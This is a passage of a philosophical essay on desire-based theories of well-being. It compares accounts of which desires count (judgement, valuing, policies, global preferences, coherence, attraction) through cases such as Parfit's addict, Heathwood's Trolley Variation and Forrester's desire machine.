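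Dale Dorsey leaves desire out of his theory. In *Subjectivism without Desire* (2012), he argues that to value something is to believe that it is good for oneself. On his view, what is good for people is what they would believe to be good for them if their beliefs were coherent and complete. If Parfit's addict would not believe, under those conditions, that the injections are good for her, then they aren't good for her, however strongly she craves them. Barrett's point about crude relativism suggests that a theory like this need not be circular.

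But it is hard to see what would support the belief that something is good for oneself. Suppose a man wonders whether gardening is good for him. On Dorsey's view the answer depends on what he would believe, which gives him no reason to believe either answer. In practice he will think about how much he likes being in the garden and how flat he feels in winter. If those are his reasons for believing that gardening is good for him, they may also be what makes it good for him, and his belief would then be only evidence that it is.

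*Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, raises a related objection to theories on which a life goes as well as the person judges it to be going. On such a theory, anyone could have a perfect life just by deciding that it is perfect, even for an irrelevant reason, such as that two is a prime number. The paper calls this automaximisation. The objection has less force against Dorsey's theory, because people can't choose their beliefs in this way and his conditions require their beliefs to fit together. But someone with eccentric but coherent beliefs might still believe that something pointless was good for him, and Dorsey's theory would imply that it was.

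Jason Raibley and Valerie Tiberius both treat desire as part of valuing. In *Well-Being and the Priority of Values* (2010), Raibley holds that people do well when they realise their values, and that valuing something is, roughly, caring about it stably and identifying with that caring. Heathwood thinks this may even be a second-order desire theory. In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), Tiberius describes valuing as a fairly stable pattern of desires, emotions and judgements about reasons. A man who values his friendship with his brother wants to see him, is hurt when his brother doesn't call, and thinks the friendship gives him a reason to make the long drive. On her view, his life goes well to the extent that he fulfils values that suit his emotional make-up and that he can pursue together over time.

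On both theories, a desire matters when it is part of how a person values something. This rules out Radio Man's disposition, which comes with no emotion and no judgement in its favour. Small desires are harder to account for, since someone who wants lemonade on a hot walk doesn't have a stable pattern of emotions about lemonade. A value theorist can reply that she values enjoyment in general, and that drinking the lemonade is an instance of it. That seems right, but the same reply admits anything she enjoys, and her enjoyment then explains why the lemonade counts.

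### When judgement and enthusiasm come apart

In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson conceded that his earlier view had been too rationalistic. People sometimes throw themselves into something they find fun or thrilling but don't judge best. They think it a pity that it isn't also the best thing to do, but they don't feel overpowered.

We can push the case further than Watson did. Imagine a retired surveyor who spends his evenings throwing playing cards into a hat. He thinks this is completely worthless, and cheerfully says so, but he looks forward to it from lunchtime and is delighted whenever he gets all fifty-two in. A rule that counts only what he judges worthwhile gives these evenings no weight, but it's hard to believe they add nothing to his life.

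One could reply that the surveyor must, deep down, think the game worth playing. Goldman (2022), in *Desire versus judgment subjectivism about welfare*, argues that a typical desire already includes an implicit judgement in favour of its object, and uses this to reinterpret cases in which people seem to have welfare without judging that anything is good for them. But if wanting something with enthusiasm is enough to show that a person judges it good, the judgement can't separate genuine desires from the rest. Goldman also allows for atypical cases in which the judgement is missing or opposes the rest of the desire. He thinks these depend on which parts belong or connect to the person's most central rational desires. The surveyor's evenings may then not count towards his welfare, because throwing cards into a hat is unlikely to be central to anyone.

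Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn acts against his judgement on something that matters much more. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, though he grew up believing that this is theft from Jim's owner. He writes a letter to turn Jim in, remembers their time together on the river, tears the letter up and resigns himself to hell. If Huck's standpoint lies in his judgements, then his loyalty to Jim merely moves him, like the mother's urge. Most readers think his loyalty is the best part of him and his judgement came from other people.

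Whether Jim's freedom benefits Huck is partly a question of scope, because Huck wants it for Jim's sake. But Huck also wants Jim's company for himself, and it would be perverse to say that their days on the raft do him no good just because he has picked up the opinions of a slaveholding town. Dorsey could reply that Huck's judgement is about right and wrong, and that he might still judge the friendship good for him, though he expects to go to hell for it. Tiberius could say that most of what makes up valuing is present, and that Huck would value the friendship fully if his moral beliefs improved. Goldman's simpler answer is that people can fail to recognise values that their behaviour reveals, which seems true of Huck. But on this view a person can value something without endorsing it, so endorsement is no longer the mark of a genuine desire.

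A depressed person can also judge something to be good without feeling any enthusiasm for it. A depressed pianist may still believe that music is the best thing in her life, yet feel nothing at the thought of playing. Mogensen discusses a similar case from Dorsey's later work. Stan, a successful city lawyer, judges that it would be good for him to move to a small town near his family and friends, but he is so burnt out that he feels nothing at the prospect. Dorsey thinks that Stan still values small-town life, and concludes that valuing need not involve feeling.

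Mogensen replies that burn-out may only be masking Stan's disposition to warm to the idea, much as packing stops a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. To test this, he changes the story so that nothing masks the disposition. Stan is now full of energy and enjoys the city. He still sincerely believes the small town would be best for him, but whenever he visits it he becomes glum and finds it harder and harder to get out of bed. Mogensen thinks this Stan is mistaken about his own good. He allows that intuitions may differ, but it is hard to see what the move would do for Stan apart from confirming his belief.

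If valuing requires only a disposition to feel, the pianist still values music, because she would respond to it if her depression lifted. But a concert tonight might still do her no good. Ian Tully raised this problem for desire theories with the example of a severely depressed person who gets his favourite meal for dinner and feels no satisfaction. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, answers that the man may want to enjoy the meal, not just eat it, in which case he hasn't got what he wanted.

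The same answer works for the pianist if she values playing with pleasure, but not for values whose fulfilment involves no enjoyment. Suppose she also values her daughter's recovery from an illness, partly for her own sake, and the daughter recovers while the pianist is too depressed to feel anything about it. If the pianist still believes that the recovery is good for her, and would believe it under Dorsey's conditions, he has to say that she benefits now. Mogensen has to deny this because he thinks that a welfare good must involve some feeling in the person it benefits, and neither verdict is obviously wrong.

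Values are more helpful in explaining why depression is bad for people. Tully's main objection to desire theories is that severe depression weakens or removes desires, and a desire that no longer exists can't be frustrated. Mariqueo-Russell cites the testimony of a man who underwent electroshock therapy so that he could face his son's wedding, but couldn't get out of bed on the day. He clearly still valued being there, and he lost something by missing it. But he also said that missing it broke his heart, so his feelings had survived along with his judgement. Mariqueo-Russell takes the case to show that depression can leave a desire intact but stop it from motivating. If so, a desire theory can explain the man's loss as well as an appeal to his values can.

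Jane, an imaginary patient in Andrew Spaid's work on depression, has lost her motivation and also believes that nothing is worth doing. She therefore refuses a treatment that she knows would give her back a normal life. A theory that counts only what she currently values implies that she loses nothing by refusing. To explain why refusing is bad for her, the theory's defenders would have to appeal to what she would value if she were well, and then explain why those values determine what is good for her now.

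### Policies that organise a life

Michael Bratman, like Watson, looks for something with more authority than a second-order desire, but he doesn't think judgements about value are enough. People often judge that several ways of living are equally good and still have to settle on one. A woman who thinks politics and medicine are equally worthwhile may become a doctor and from then on give little weight to her political ambitions, without thinking any less of politics. In the essays collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), Bratman calls such commitments self-governing policies. They are standing intentions to treat certain desires as reasons when deciding what to do, and to give others little or no weight.

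Plans and policies get their authority from what they contribute to a life over time. A student's plan in January to finish her degree in June affects which jobs she applies for in March, and in June she can look back and see that she carried it out. On a view of personal identity that goes back to John Locke, psychological connections like these help to make someone the same person over time. Policies about which desires to treat as reasons create such connections across decades. So when such a policy supports a desire and doesn't conflict with the person's other policies, Bratman thinks that the person supports the desire too. A passing wish to be fonder of olives is a higher-order desire, but it lacks this authority because it does nothing to connect the parts of a life. The regress also stops, because a policy's authority comes from this role and doesn't depend on endorsement by a further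 policy.

Bratman is explaining self-government, but we can borrow his idea to set the weights, so that g is 1 for the desires that someone's policies treat as reasons. This gives the right result for Frankfurt's physician, who wants to feel a craving but does not intend to treat it as a reason to take the drug. Parfit's addict may well have a policy of injecting herself promptly every morning. But if she does this only because waiting would hurt, the desire she treats as a reason is her desire to avoid pain.

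People can organise their lives around bad ideas as thoroughly as around good ones. Suppose the man who is ashamed of his love had decided at twenty never to give it any weight, and had chosen his town, his job and his friends accordingly. Few of his attitudes have done more to organise his life, and perhaps he has governed himself. Once or twice a year he lapses and spends a Sunday with the man he loves. Bratman's account explains why the policy represents his own standpoint when he condemns these lapses, but it gives no reason to think that the Sundays do him no good.

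A policy can also be a sacrifice. If a woman decides to ignore her wish to travel for as long as her mother needs her, we want to say that she is giving something up. But we can't say this if her policy has already reduced the weight of the wish to zero.

### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit also handles the case of the addict by looking beyond her momentary desires. He would count only what he calls global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict already took her morning cravings into account when she formed her preference for a life without the addiction, so Parfit does not count them again.

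Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, finds it hard to say which preferences are global. Even Parfit's hope of becoming a philosopher was not about his whole life. If a preference about part of a life, considered as a whole, is enough, then the addict's desire for each injection would also be global, because each injection is part of her life and she can consider it as a whole while she craves it.

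Parfit has a second argument for global preferences. He compares fifty years of great happiness, achievement and love with an indefinitely long life that contains a few small pleasures each day. If we add up satisfactions, the drab life eventually has the higher total, but Parfit would prefer the fifty years and thinks them the better life. Heathwood replies with a series of lives, each twice as long as the one before and about 95 per cent as good at every moment. Each life seems better than the one before, since it contains 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 times as much good. After ninety steps, a day is worth only about 1 per cent of a day in the first life, because 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.01. Yet if each life is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Someone who prefers each life to its predecessor but also prefers the first to the last has inconsistent global preferences, and it is unclear why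 those should determine what is good for them.

Global preferences also depend on which life a person is leading. Parfit imagines that if he stays at home to read *King Lear*, he will be glad all evening that he didn't go to a party, and that if he goes to the party, he will be glad that he didn't stay at home. If we counted only the preferences he actually has, whichever evening he chose would be the better one. He concludes that we should also consider the preferences he would have had in the alternative. Heathwood agrees. Suppose a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all and stop missing your old life. Heathwood accepts a conclusion that many people will dislike: if more of your desires would be satisfied in the new life, it would be better for you. He would still turn it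 down himself.

People change their minds about how their lives are going. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, objects that if a woman approves of her life at thirty and deplores it at sixty, a theory that ranks lives by her attitudes has to make the value of her whole life relative to a date. He thinks this makes no more sense than asking how long her life was relative to a date. *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, which argues that the global theory is the same as the life satisfaction theory, presents such changes of mind as part of the theory's appeal. It suggests that someone who was very satisfied with a hard-partying youth should be free to decide later that those years went badly. Some philosophers have proposed averaging a person's attitudes over time, but then she no longer has the final word at any age, which was what made her global preferences seem authoritative.

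### Trolley Variation and Heathwood's dilemma

Heathwood argues against ranking lives by preference with an example called Trolley Variation. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. You can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill only you. You think each of the five matters just as much as you do, so you pull the lever. You knew what would happen and chose what you most preferred. The view that the best life for you is the one you prefer overall therefore has the absurd implication that you acted in your own best interest.

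Adding up satisfactions gives a better answer. Suppose your desire to save the workers has strength 1,000, and you would otherwise have lived another forty years in which satisfactions exceeded frustrations by 5 units a day. Pulling the lever gives you 1,000 units, whereas leaving it alone would have given you 40 × 365 × 5 − 1,000 = 72,000, after subtracting the frustration of your desire to save them.

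But adding up satisfactions also gave Parfit's addict 182,500 units. Using global preferences gives the right result for the addict but the wrong one for the trolley case, and adding up satisfactions does the reverse. Heathwood compares the two cases to Scylla and Charybdis.

The global theory would still fail if it required people to be better informed. In a case Mark Overvold published in 1980, a father disguises his suicide as an accident so that his life insurance will pay for his four sons to go to college. Heathwood adds that the father vividly understands the long and satisfying life he could have had instead. He prefers to die anyway, and his death is still a sacrifice.

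Parfit's best reply is probably that Trolley Variation is a problem about which preferences count. Your wish that the five live is for their sake, and you may still prefer, for your own sake, to go on living. If we count only what people prefer for their own sake, as Barrett proposes, the global theory no longer implies that dying was best for you. But this reply doesn't obviously cover every sacrifice. Robert Adams, whom Heathwood quotes, points out that someone may tell the truth or refuse to humiliate herself when this leaves her much worse off and helps nobody. Her preference for an honest life is about her own life as a whole and isn't directed at anyone else. Barrett could say that she wants it for the sake of honesty, but this assumes that things can be done for honesty's sake in the same sense as for a person's.

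Another reply is that the choice doesn't show what you most wanted. Mariqueo-Russell argues that a weaker desire can motivate someone more powerfully than a stronger one. A volunteer who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution may want much more to be in the park, and feel that desire the whole time. Perhaps you, too, had a stronger desire to live. This describes many sacrifices well, but Overvold's father could want his sons' education more than anything else, and his death would be no less of a sacrifice if he did.

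Those who prefer to add up satisfactions can question Parfit's addict instead. Parfit holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. The addict strongly wants the injection and still wants it while she knows it is happening, so Heathwood argues that by Parfit's own theory she must enjoy it. If she does, giving her the drug looks more like introducing her to coffee than like harming her. Parfit could answer that she wants to be injected but doesn't want the experience of it, just as someone may want to be baptised without caring how the water feels, so the injection need not be pleasant. Heathwood would then exclude the craving because its object doesn't attract her. He would also exclude the desire to make a sacrifice for an ideal that doesn't attract the person.

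A theory could also combine the two methods by adding up all of a person's satisfactions except those of desires she would prefer, on the whole, to live without. This would exclude the addict's cravings but count in full the forty years lost on the side track, because you had nothing against the desires you would have satisfied in those years. But the theory is very close to the earlier proposal to count every desire except those the person wants not to have, and it also excludes the Sundays of the man who is ashamed of his love.

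Heathwood describes a similar case, in which a severe religious upbringing has left someone with a preference against certain innocent pleasures that she regularly gets. He says it would be best for her to lose the aversion and, if she can't, to enjoy the pleasures and put up with the aversion. He thinks the addict's wish to be free of her harmless drug deserves no more deference than this aversion. Each woman prefers, on the whole, a life without the thing she keeps wanting, so that preference alone can't justify siding with the addict's wish and against the believer's aversion, as many people will want to do. The difference might lie in what else they care about, since nothing else in the addict's life gives her any reason to want the injections, while the believer's pleasures may fit well with almost everything she loves.

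## Coherence with a person's other attitudes

If Parfit's addict lost her craving, her friendships, interests and hopes would stay the same. The religious woman would lose more if she stopped wanting her forbidden pleasure. Suppose that pleasure is dancing. Her desire to dance fits with her love of music, her fondness for her friends and her idea of a good evening, and it conflicts only with an aversion left over from childhood.

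On a coherence account, a desire is genuine to the extent that the person's other attitudes support it and do not conflict with it. The desire to dance therefore counts as genuine, but the desire for the injections does not.

The coherence account avoids the problem of authority because no single attitude needs special standing. A second-order desire can count against a first-order one, but so can any other attitude, and several attitudes together can outweigh the second-order desire. Whittingham, in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, criticises "hierarchical" accounts for putting certain privileged parts of the self in control. The regress also stops, since attitudes at the same level can support one another. On this account, even the man who is ashamed of loving another man may benefit from his Sundays. His shame counts against them, but he also admires the other man's kindness,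 likes his jokes and plans his week around seeing him.

A coherence account doesn't require reflection either. The woman in the shed likes solitude and bad weather, and her desire to listen to the rain fits with both, whether or not she has thought about it. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that theories requiring rational self-appraisal either ask too little and meet counterexamples, or ask so much that they exclude people who seem to govern themselves. Ahlin (2018), in *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?*, points out that nobody can currently observe whether a person endorses a desire on reflection. It is often easier to notice that a desire is out of character, which gives coherence accounts a practical advantage.

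### What counts as support

Ekstrom (1993), in *A coherence theory of autonomy*, holds that people act autonomously when they act in line with their "most true or central" self, which she takes to be a coherent set of attitudes. Evanston (2023) explains in *Perpetual Openness* that a belief or desire can enter this set only if the person thinks it meets some standard of goodness, though the person may choose the standard. A person's other preferences and beliefs support a preference by giving reasons for it, and these reasons also support each other. They conflict with the preference if acting on it would leave the person divided. The retired surveyor's desire to play his card game can't enter the set, whether or not it coheres with his other attitudes, because he thinks the game is worthless.

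In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) argue that praise and blame depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind an action are integrated into the whole personality. These attitudes are well integrated when they are deep and don't conflict with other deep attitudes, whether or not the person approves of them. Arpaly and Schroeder use this to explain why people like Huckleberry Finn deserve praise for doing right against their own moral convictions. Huck's loyalty to Jim is deep, so it can represent him even though he condemns it. On this view a desire doesn't strictly need support from other attitudes, as long as it is deep and no other deep attitude opposes it.

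In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith holds that we find out whether something is worth wanting by asking whether the desire for it would belong to a more unified and better justified set of desires. Suppose a man wants to help the neighbours on his left but not those on his right. A general desire to help his neighbours would make sense of the first desire and make the exception look arbitrary, so he has reason to acquire the general desire and drop the exception. For Smith, a desire has support if a more general desire explains and justifies it, and it conflicts with the rest if no more general desire can.

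Goldman comes closest to what a desire theorist of welfare needs. In *Desire versus judgment subjectivism about welfare*, he holds that a desire is supported by its connection to the person's most central rational desires, or deep concerns, which she need not endorse. He also thinks satisfying these desires determines welfare only when the person knows they are satisfied, so he would disagree with Parfit about the man who never discovers that others are deceiving him.

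Of these four theories, only Goldman's is about welfare. Ekstrom's is about autonomy, Arpaly and Schroeder's about praise and blame, and Smith's about what we have reason to do. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, connects the subjects by definition, using "authentic" for exactly those preferences whose satisfaction makes our lives go well. But a definition can't show that the property that makes an action autonomous is also the one that makes satisfying a preference beneficial. Mogensen gives a reason to doubt this by imagining an agent, Artemis, who forms coherent and fairly accurate judgements about what to do and acts on them, but has no emotions, moods or other feelings. He thinks that she is autonomous, but that nothing can be good or bad for her.

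The reasons for identifying the self with coherent attitudes also apply better to autonomy than to welfare. According to Evanston, Ekstrom gives three: coherent attitudes last, we are most willing to defend them, and we can act on them without inner conflict. These are good reasons to think that an action comes from the person. It is less clear why satisfying a desire should benefit someone more because the desire will last or because she could defend it. The woman in the shed, for example, would have little to say in defence of the rain. Freedom from inner conflict is pleasant, but a desire theory already counts it because people want it.

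### Three desires and a score

The following illustration uses a cruder measure of coherence than any of these philosophers proposes. It compares a desire with five of the person's other attitudes, scoring +1 for each that supports the desire, −1 for each that conflicts with it, and 0 for the rest. The weight g is the total divided by five, or 0 if the total is negative.

Suppose a woman has three desires. She has Radio Man's disposition to turn on radios. Last week she heard a cello for the first time, and now she longs to play one. Every morning she also spends an hour washing her hands in a fixed order. The washing doesn't appeal to her and brings no relief, but she is driven to complete the ritual for its own sake, even when she knows her hands are clean.

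| Her other attitudes | Turning on radios | Playing the cello | Washing her hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that dirty hands could kill her children | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Desire that her children stay healthy | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Plan to keep an hour free each morning for washing | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Judgement that a good mother sticks to her routines | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Wish for a quiet house | −1 | −1 | 0 |
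| Total | −1 | −1 | +4 |
| Weight (g) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

If the compulsion to wash has strength 5, the ritual adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 units of welfare a day, or 1,460 a year. Playing the cello adds nothing, however much she longs for it. The exact figures depend on how we divide up her attitudes. For example, we could replace her belief about dirty hands with one belief about each hand, which would give the ritual an extra point. But a better way of counting wouldn't obviously change which of the two ranks higher.

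The account correctly denies that Radio Man's disposition is a genuine desire because it is isolated from everything else he cares about, but any new enthusiasm without a history is isolated in the same way. Ahlin cites a view on which an action is inauthentic if it is unusual, important and without apparent explanation. That description fits a compulsion, but it also fits falling in love with the cello at fifty. Some isolated desires are merely odd, such as the desire to count blades of grass, and Bruckner (2016) argues in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* that even these can contribute to welfare.

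A general desire to enjoy herself would support the desire involving the cello and not the one involving the radios, and would raise the cello's score to 0. But as with the lemonade, her enjoyment would then distinguish the two desires, rather than how well they fit with her other attitudes.

Smith's test doesn't distinguish between them either. We could make her longing part of a more unified set by adding a general desire to make music, but we could do the same for the radios by adding a general desire that electrical appliances be on. If the first addition is an improvement and the second is absurd, this must be because music is more worth wanting than running appliances, but we were supposed to use the test to find out what is worth wanting.

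### Compulsions that support themselves

The handwashing case is a more serious problem than the cello case, because the account gives the desire to wash nearly full weight. It is also realistic, since people who keep doing something tend to find reasons for it and arrange their lives around it.

Gough (2025), in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, calls this the problem of tyrannical coherence. His main example is some people with anorexia, though he doesn't claim that all or most cases are like this. Such a person may have freely decided to lose some weight before she was ill, but over time the desire comes to dominate her mind. When another attitude conflicts with it, she revises that attitude, and in extreme cases she gives up even her desire to live. Her attitudes end up fitting together very well, but only because the illness has removed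 those that didn't fit.

The simple score shows how strange this is. Suppose two attitudes initially support a desire and three conflict with it, for a total of −1. If the illness gradually turns the three opposing attitudes into supporting ones, the total rises to +5 and the weight from 0 to 1. On a coherence account, the person therefore gains more from pursuing the aim as the illness progresses. Any remaining wish to live then conflicts with the person's other attitudes, so the account discredits it.

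Gough asks whether such a person can validly refuse treatment. He directs the objection partly at Jonathan Pugh, whose theory resembles Ekstrom's. For Pugh, people act autonomously if they want to be moved by the desire they act on, and this preference coheres with their other preferences and with what they accept as true. Pugh leans towards giving such a refusal legal weight. That position is defensible in law, where the alternative is to let officials override people whose values they dislike. It is much harder to accept as a claim about welfare, because someone can have a right to make a decision that does her no good.

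Indoctrination creates similar systems of attitudes, but it is a less decisive counterexample. In a case invented by Alfred Mele, a philosophy student named Beth is secretly brainwashed at her professors' request so that she drops her hobbies and puts philosophy before everything else. This makes her psychologically identical to her single-minded colleague Ann. Pugh holds that the new Beth is autonomous, although her professors wronged her. Gough thinks that Beth's attitudes now interact harmoniously, unlike those of the person with anorexia. If the new Beth loves philosophy as much as Ann does, it is not absurd to say that a good day's work benefits her as it benefits Ann. Those who disagree usually object to how she got her desires, which we can't learn from the coherence of her present attitudes.

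Evanston describes a housewife whose conservative upbringing taught her that women find fulfilment at home, and who is happy there. Her beliefs and values support each other, and her happiness seems to confirm them. Evanston argues that conflicting attitudes might make her more autonomous, because they could lead her to question what she learned. That may be right about autonomy, but it doesn't show that her present satisfactions are worthless to her. The handwashing case is a clearer failure, because the woman who washes her hands would see the washing as worthless even if nobody had ever influenced her.

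### Conflicting loves and sparse minds

The account also undercounts losses when people want incompatible things. Suppose a woman wants both to live near her sister in Lisbon and to stay on the farm in Norway where she grew up. Two of her attitudes support moving and conflict with staying, two do the reverse, and one is neutral. Each desire scores 0, so each has a weight of 0. If both desires have strength 10 and she ends up in Leeds instead, the simple sum gives −10 − 10 = −20. The coherence account gives 0, as if she had lost nothing.

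A simple sum of satisfied and unsatisfied desires already counts the harm of conflict. If a person wants to live in each of two places and can't do both, at least one desire will go unsatisfied and count against her. A coherence account counts the conflict a second time by reducing the desires' weights, which understates the loss that makes the conflict painful.

A defender could say that only some conflicts matter. *Autonomy and Personal Integration* (2005) notes that Frankfurt and Watson agreed that an action is less autonomous if it comes from an attitude that conflicts with certain others, but disagreed about which conflicts have this effect. The woman doesn't object to either of her wishes, so if only objections matter, both wishes keep their weight. But then the account has to explain why disapproval can reduce a desire's weight when other conflicting attitudes can't, which is the problem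 of authority it was supposed to avoid.

Requiring coherence also causes a different problem for people with few attitudes. A man with advanced dementia, for example, may no longer make plans and may remember little, but still brighten whenever his wife sings and want her to go on. He has few other attitudes that could support this desire. If a desire needs support, her singing does him little or no good, which is hard to believe. We could say instead, with Arpaly and Schroeder, that lack of conflict is enough if the desire is deep. But if depth depends on connections to other attitudes, his desire isn't deep, and if it depends only on how strongly the desire moves him, Radio Man's disposition could be deep too. If we dropped the depth requirement, any disposition to turn on radios would count as a genuine desire as long as it didn't conflict with the person's other attitudes.

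### Depth, time and independent support

Weighting attitudes by depth increases the weight of the handwashing, even though it seems right that a mother's concern for her children should matter more than a passing wish for a quiet house. If we give her desire for their health a depth of 3 and her other attitudes a depth of 1, and multiply each score by the depth, the handwashing scores 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6 out of a possible 7, so its weight rises from 0.8 to about 0.86. This happens because compulsions tend to attach to what people care about most. A man who spends the night checking the stove, for example, probably cares whether his house burns down.

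Goldman may be able to avoid this result, because he requires the central desires to be rational. The mother's concern for her children is rational, but it supports the washing only if an hour of washing protects them. If we remove her false belief about dirty hands, we also remove the concern's support for the washing, so the score falls from 4 to 2. This improvement comes from correcting her beliefs, not from coherence, and the plan and the judgement about routines still support the washing.

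Depth might also mean how strongly a person feels about what they desire. The man with dementia would then have a deep desire to hear his wife sing, and the woman a deep desire to play the cello. These are the right verdicts, but they depend on each desire alone, not on how it fits with the person's other attitudes.

Another repair is to require coherence over time. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu draw on Ekstrom to develop such an account of authenticity for patients treated with deep brain stimulation, which sometimes changes their personalities. Considering a longer period makes sense there because a patient's attitudes might fit together the day after treatment and still break sharply with the life he had led. A welfare measure with this requirement would discount sudden urges that disappear within a week.

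But a compulsion can last for decades, so the handwashing would do better the longer it went on, while the cello would do badly at first. Perhaps we should wait to see whether the woman keeps playing, and count her first month if it fits with her later life. But suppose she plays with delight every day for a month and then dies in an accident. On this proposal, the month did her less good than if she had lived and kept playing, even though every day of it was the same. Her death deprives her of the later years of playing, but it is odd to think that it also reduces how much she gained from the first month.

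The most promising repair is to exclude any support that the suspect desire produced. Suppose the mother's need for a reason to wash led her to believe that dirty hands could kill her children, and later to form the plan and the judgement about routines. If we exclude all three, only her desire for her children's health remains, and it doesn't support the washing without the belief, so the ritual scores 0. The repair also works for people with anorexia whose other values changed to fit their illness.

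Excluding the attitudes that a desire produced also removes support from loves. Suppose the woman lives and, ten years later, plays in a quartet every Thursday, has three close friends in it, thinks that Bach wrote the best music there is, and plans her holidays around festivals. All of these attitudes support her love of the cello, but that love produced them. If we exclude them, her love has no more support than it had in the first week. People's deepest attachments usually reshape their other attitudes, as parents' love for their children does.

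We need to distinguish attitudes that someone forms because she has learned something through an attachment from those she forms to justify a compulsion. Gough suggests that a desire undermines autonomy if it is fixed, meaning that it doesn't respond to the person's other attitudes, and it also either moves her with a force that is exhausting to resist or reshapes her other attitudes to fit. A fixed desire that does neither is harmless. Gough still wants to smoke, and expects he always will, but he can notice the desire and move on. He proposes that a decision is autonomous only if the person can resist the influence of any given desire or emotion on it. Someone who refuses to resist a desire may still be able to. Gough is a vegan who doesn't expect ever to change his mind, but he says he could easily decide to eat meat.

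This describes what is wrong with the handwashing better than coherence does. But it has two weaknesses as an account of genuine desire. Quinn doesn't say that Radio Man is unable to resist turning on radios, and if resisting is easy for him, his disposition passes the test. And many parents could not abandon their children whatever reasons they had to. Their love is fixed and forceful, and it has changed nearly everything else they want, yet few things do more for their welfare than being with their children.

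### Wanting whatever happens

In *The desire machine*, Forrester (2024) presents a case in which the problem affects almost all of a person's desires at once. Robert Nozick argued against hedonism by imagining an experience machine, which gives people any experiences they like, though nothing they seem to be doing is real. Forrester's machine instead uses minor neurosurgery to make a person want everything that actually happens. If it rains, she wants rain, and if she loses her job, she wants that too. She no longer has any reason to change anything, so she sinks into lethargy.

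In the simple sum, x is now +1 for every desire she has, so her total is the highest possible for desires of those strengths. Her life also goes well according to hedonism, because she is pleased with everything, but most people would think the machine had ruined it.

Forrester argues that desire theorists are led towards this result once they ask when it is good to change one's desires. If they judge a change by the desires the person has before it, nearly every change is a mistake, because someone who stops wanting a thing is less likely to bring it about. By this standard, anyone who once wanted to be an astronaut should still be trying to become one. If they instead judge a change by the desires the person has afterwards, someone who could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking would do better to acquire the desire for woodworking, because it is easier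 to satisfy. Desires that are already satisfied would be better still, and the machine provides those.

Coherence norms seem to offer a way out, because they prescribe how people should change their desires without prescribing what to want. Forrester considers five such norms. You should not desire both that something happen and that it not happen. You should not desire what you know to be impossible. If you desire each of two things, you should desire both together. You should desire the means to your ends. You should not desire something while also desiring not to desire it.

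The machine can give the woman desires that meet every one of these requirements and conflict less than anyone else's. Suppose it leaves her wanting everything that happens and nothing else. Things that happen are possible and can't contradict each other. If two things each happen, then both happen, so she wants both together. She also wants the means people took to bring them about, because those happened too. And since it is a fact that she has each of these desires, she wants to have them.

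A defender can reply that the new desires may fit with each other but don't fit with the ones she had before, and that rational change builds in small steps on what a person already wants. Forrester answers that an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those she had at five, yet nothing went wrong when she grew up. One could say that she grew up in thousands of small steps, each of which made sense at the time. But a slower machine could also work in small steps, changing one desire a day and starting with disappointments she had nearly accepted.

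*The Desire Machine* gives further reasons to doubt that coherence is enough. When people revise their beliefs to make them coherent, they keep getting new information about the world from observation, and it is unclear what would play this role for desires. Dorsey suggests that people's judgements about lives they have lived could do so, but a woman in the machine would judge her life to be excellent, and each of us has only one life to judge from. Coherence is also too easy to achieve. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted with his other desires, and a mind with no desires contains no conflict, though it would be better for such a person to want something.

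The most important objection for welfare is that the reply about small steps only gives people a reason not to enter the machine. It doesn't apply to someone who has been in it since birth, because she has no earlier desires for her present ones to break with. Her present desires also all fit together, so on a coherence account they should get full weight, and her life should count as one of the best ever lived.

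Forrester concludes that desire theorists need a standard that desires don't supply. Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, and admiration if its object is admirable. He thinks that a desire represents its object as good, and so is fitting if the object is desirable. A satisfied desire then contributes more to welfare the more fitting it is, which in effect sets g to its degree of fittingness. What is desirable can differ between individuals, as dog food is desirable for his dog but not for him. He admits that this gives up pure subjectivism, because a person's actual desires no longer settle what counts toward their welfare.

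But these weights alone don't produce the result he wants. Suppose that before she enters the machine the woman has ten fitting desires of strength 1, and six of them come true. She has at most 6 units of welfare, and fewer if her four disappointments count against her. The machine leaves the six alone and replaces the other four with desires for what happened instead. If these new desires are unfitting and have a weight of 0.1, she now has 6 + 4 × 0.1 = 6.4 units, so the machine has made her slightly better off. Forrester can answer that she will now do nothing with her life, and will lose the projects that would have been worth wanting. That seems true, but it counts against the machine only because of what she stops doing. To show that there is also something wrong with wanting each injustice that occurs, he would have to let the weights fall below zero, so that satisfying such a desire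 made her life worse. Either way, he needs to explain what makes something desirable for a particular person without defining "desirable" as "good for her to have".

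## Attraction and seeing something good in the object

The woman who has just heard a cello is attracted to playing one but not to washing her hands. Heathwood bases his account on this difference, which a coherence account doesn't capture. He holds that getting what you want benefits you in itself only if the thing attracts you, and that a mere disposition to pursue it is not enough.

### Two senses of "want"

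Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling's *Pleasure and Desire* (1969). Gosling has worked indoors all morning and longs for fresh air and the smell of country flowers. As he gets up to go out, a note arrives from an acquaintance who relies on his company to keep melancholy away and is now badly depressed. With a sinking heart, Gosling gives up his walk and spends the afternoon with the man. If asked, Gosling will say he didn't want to visit at all.

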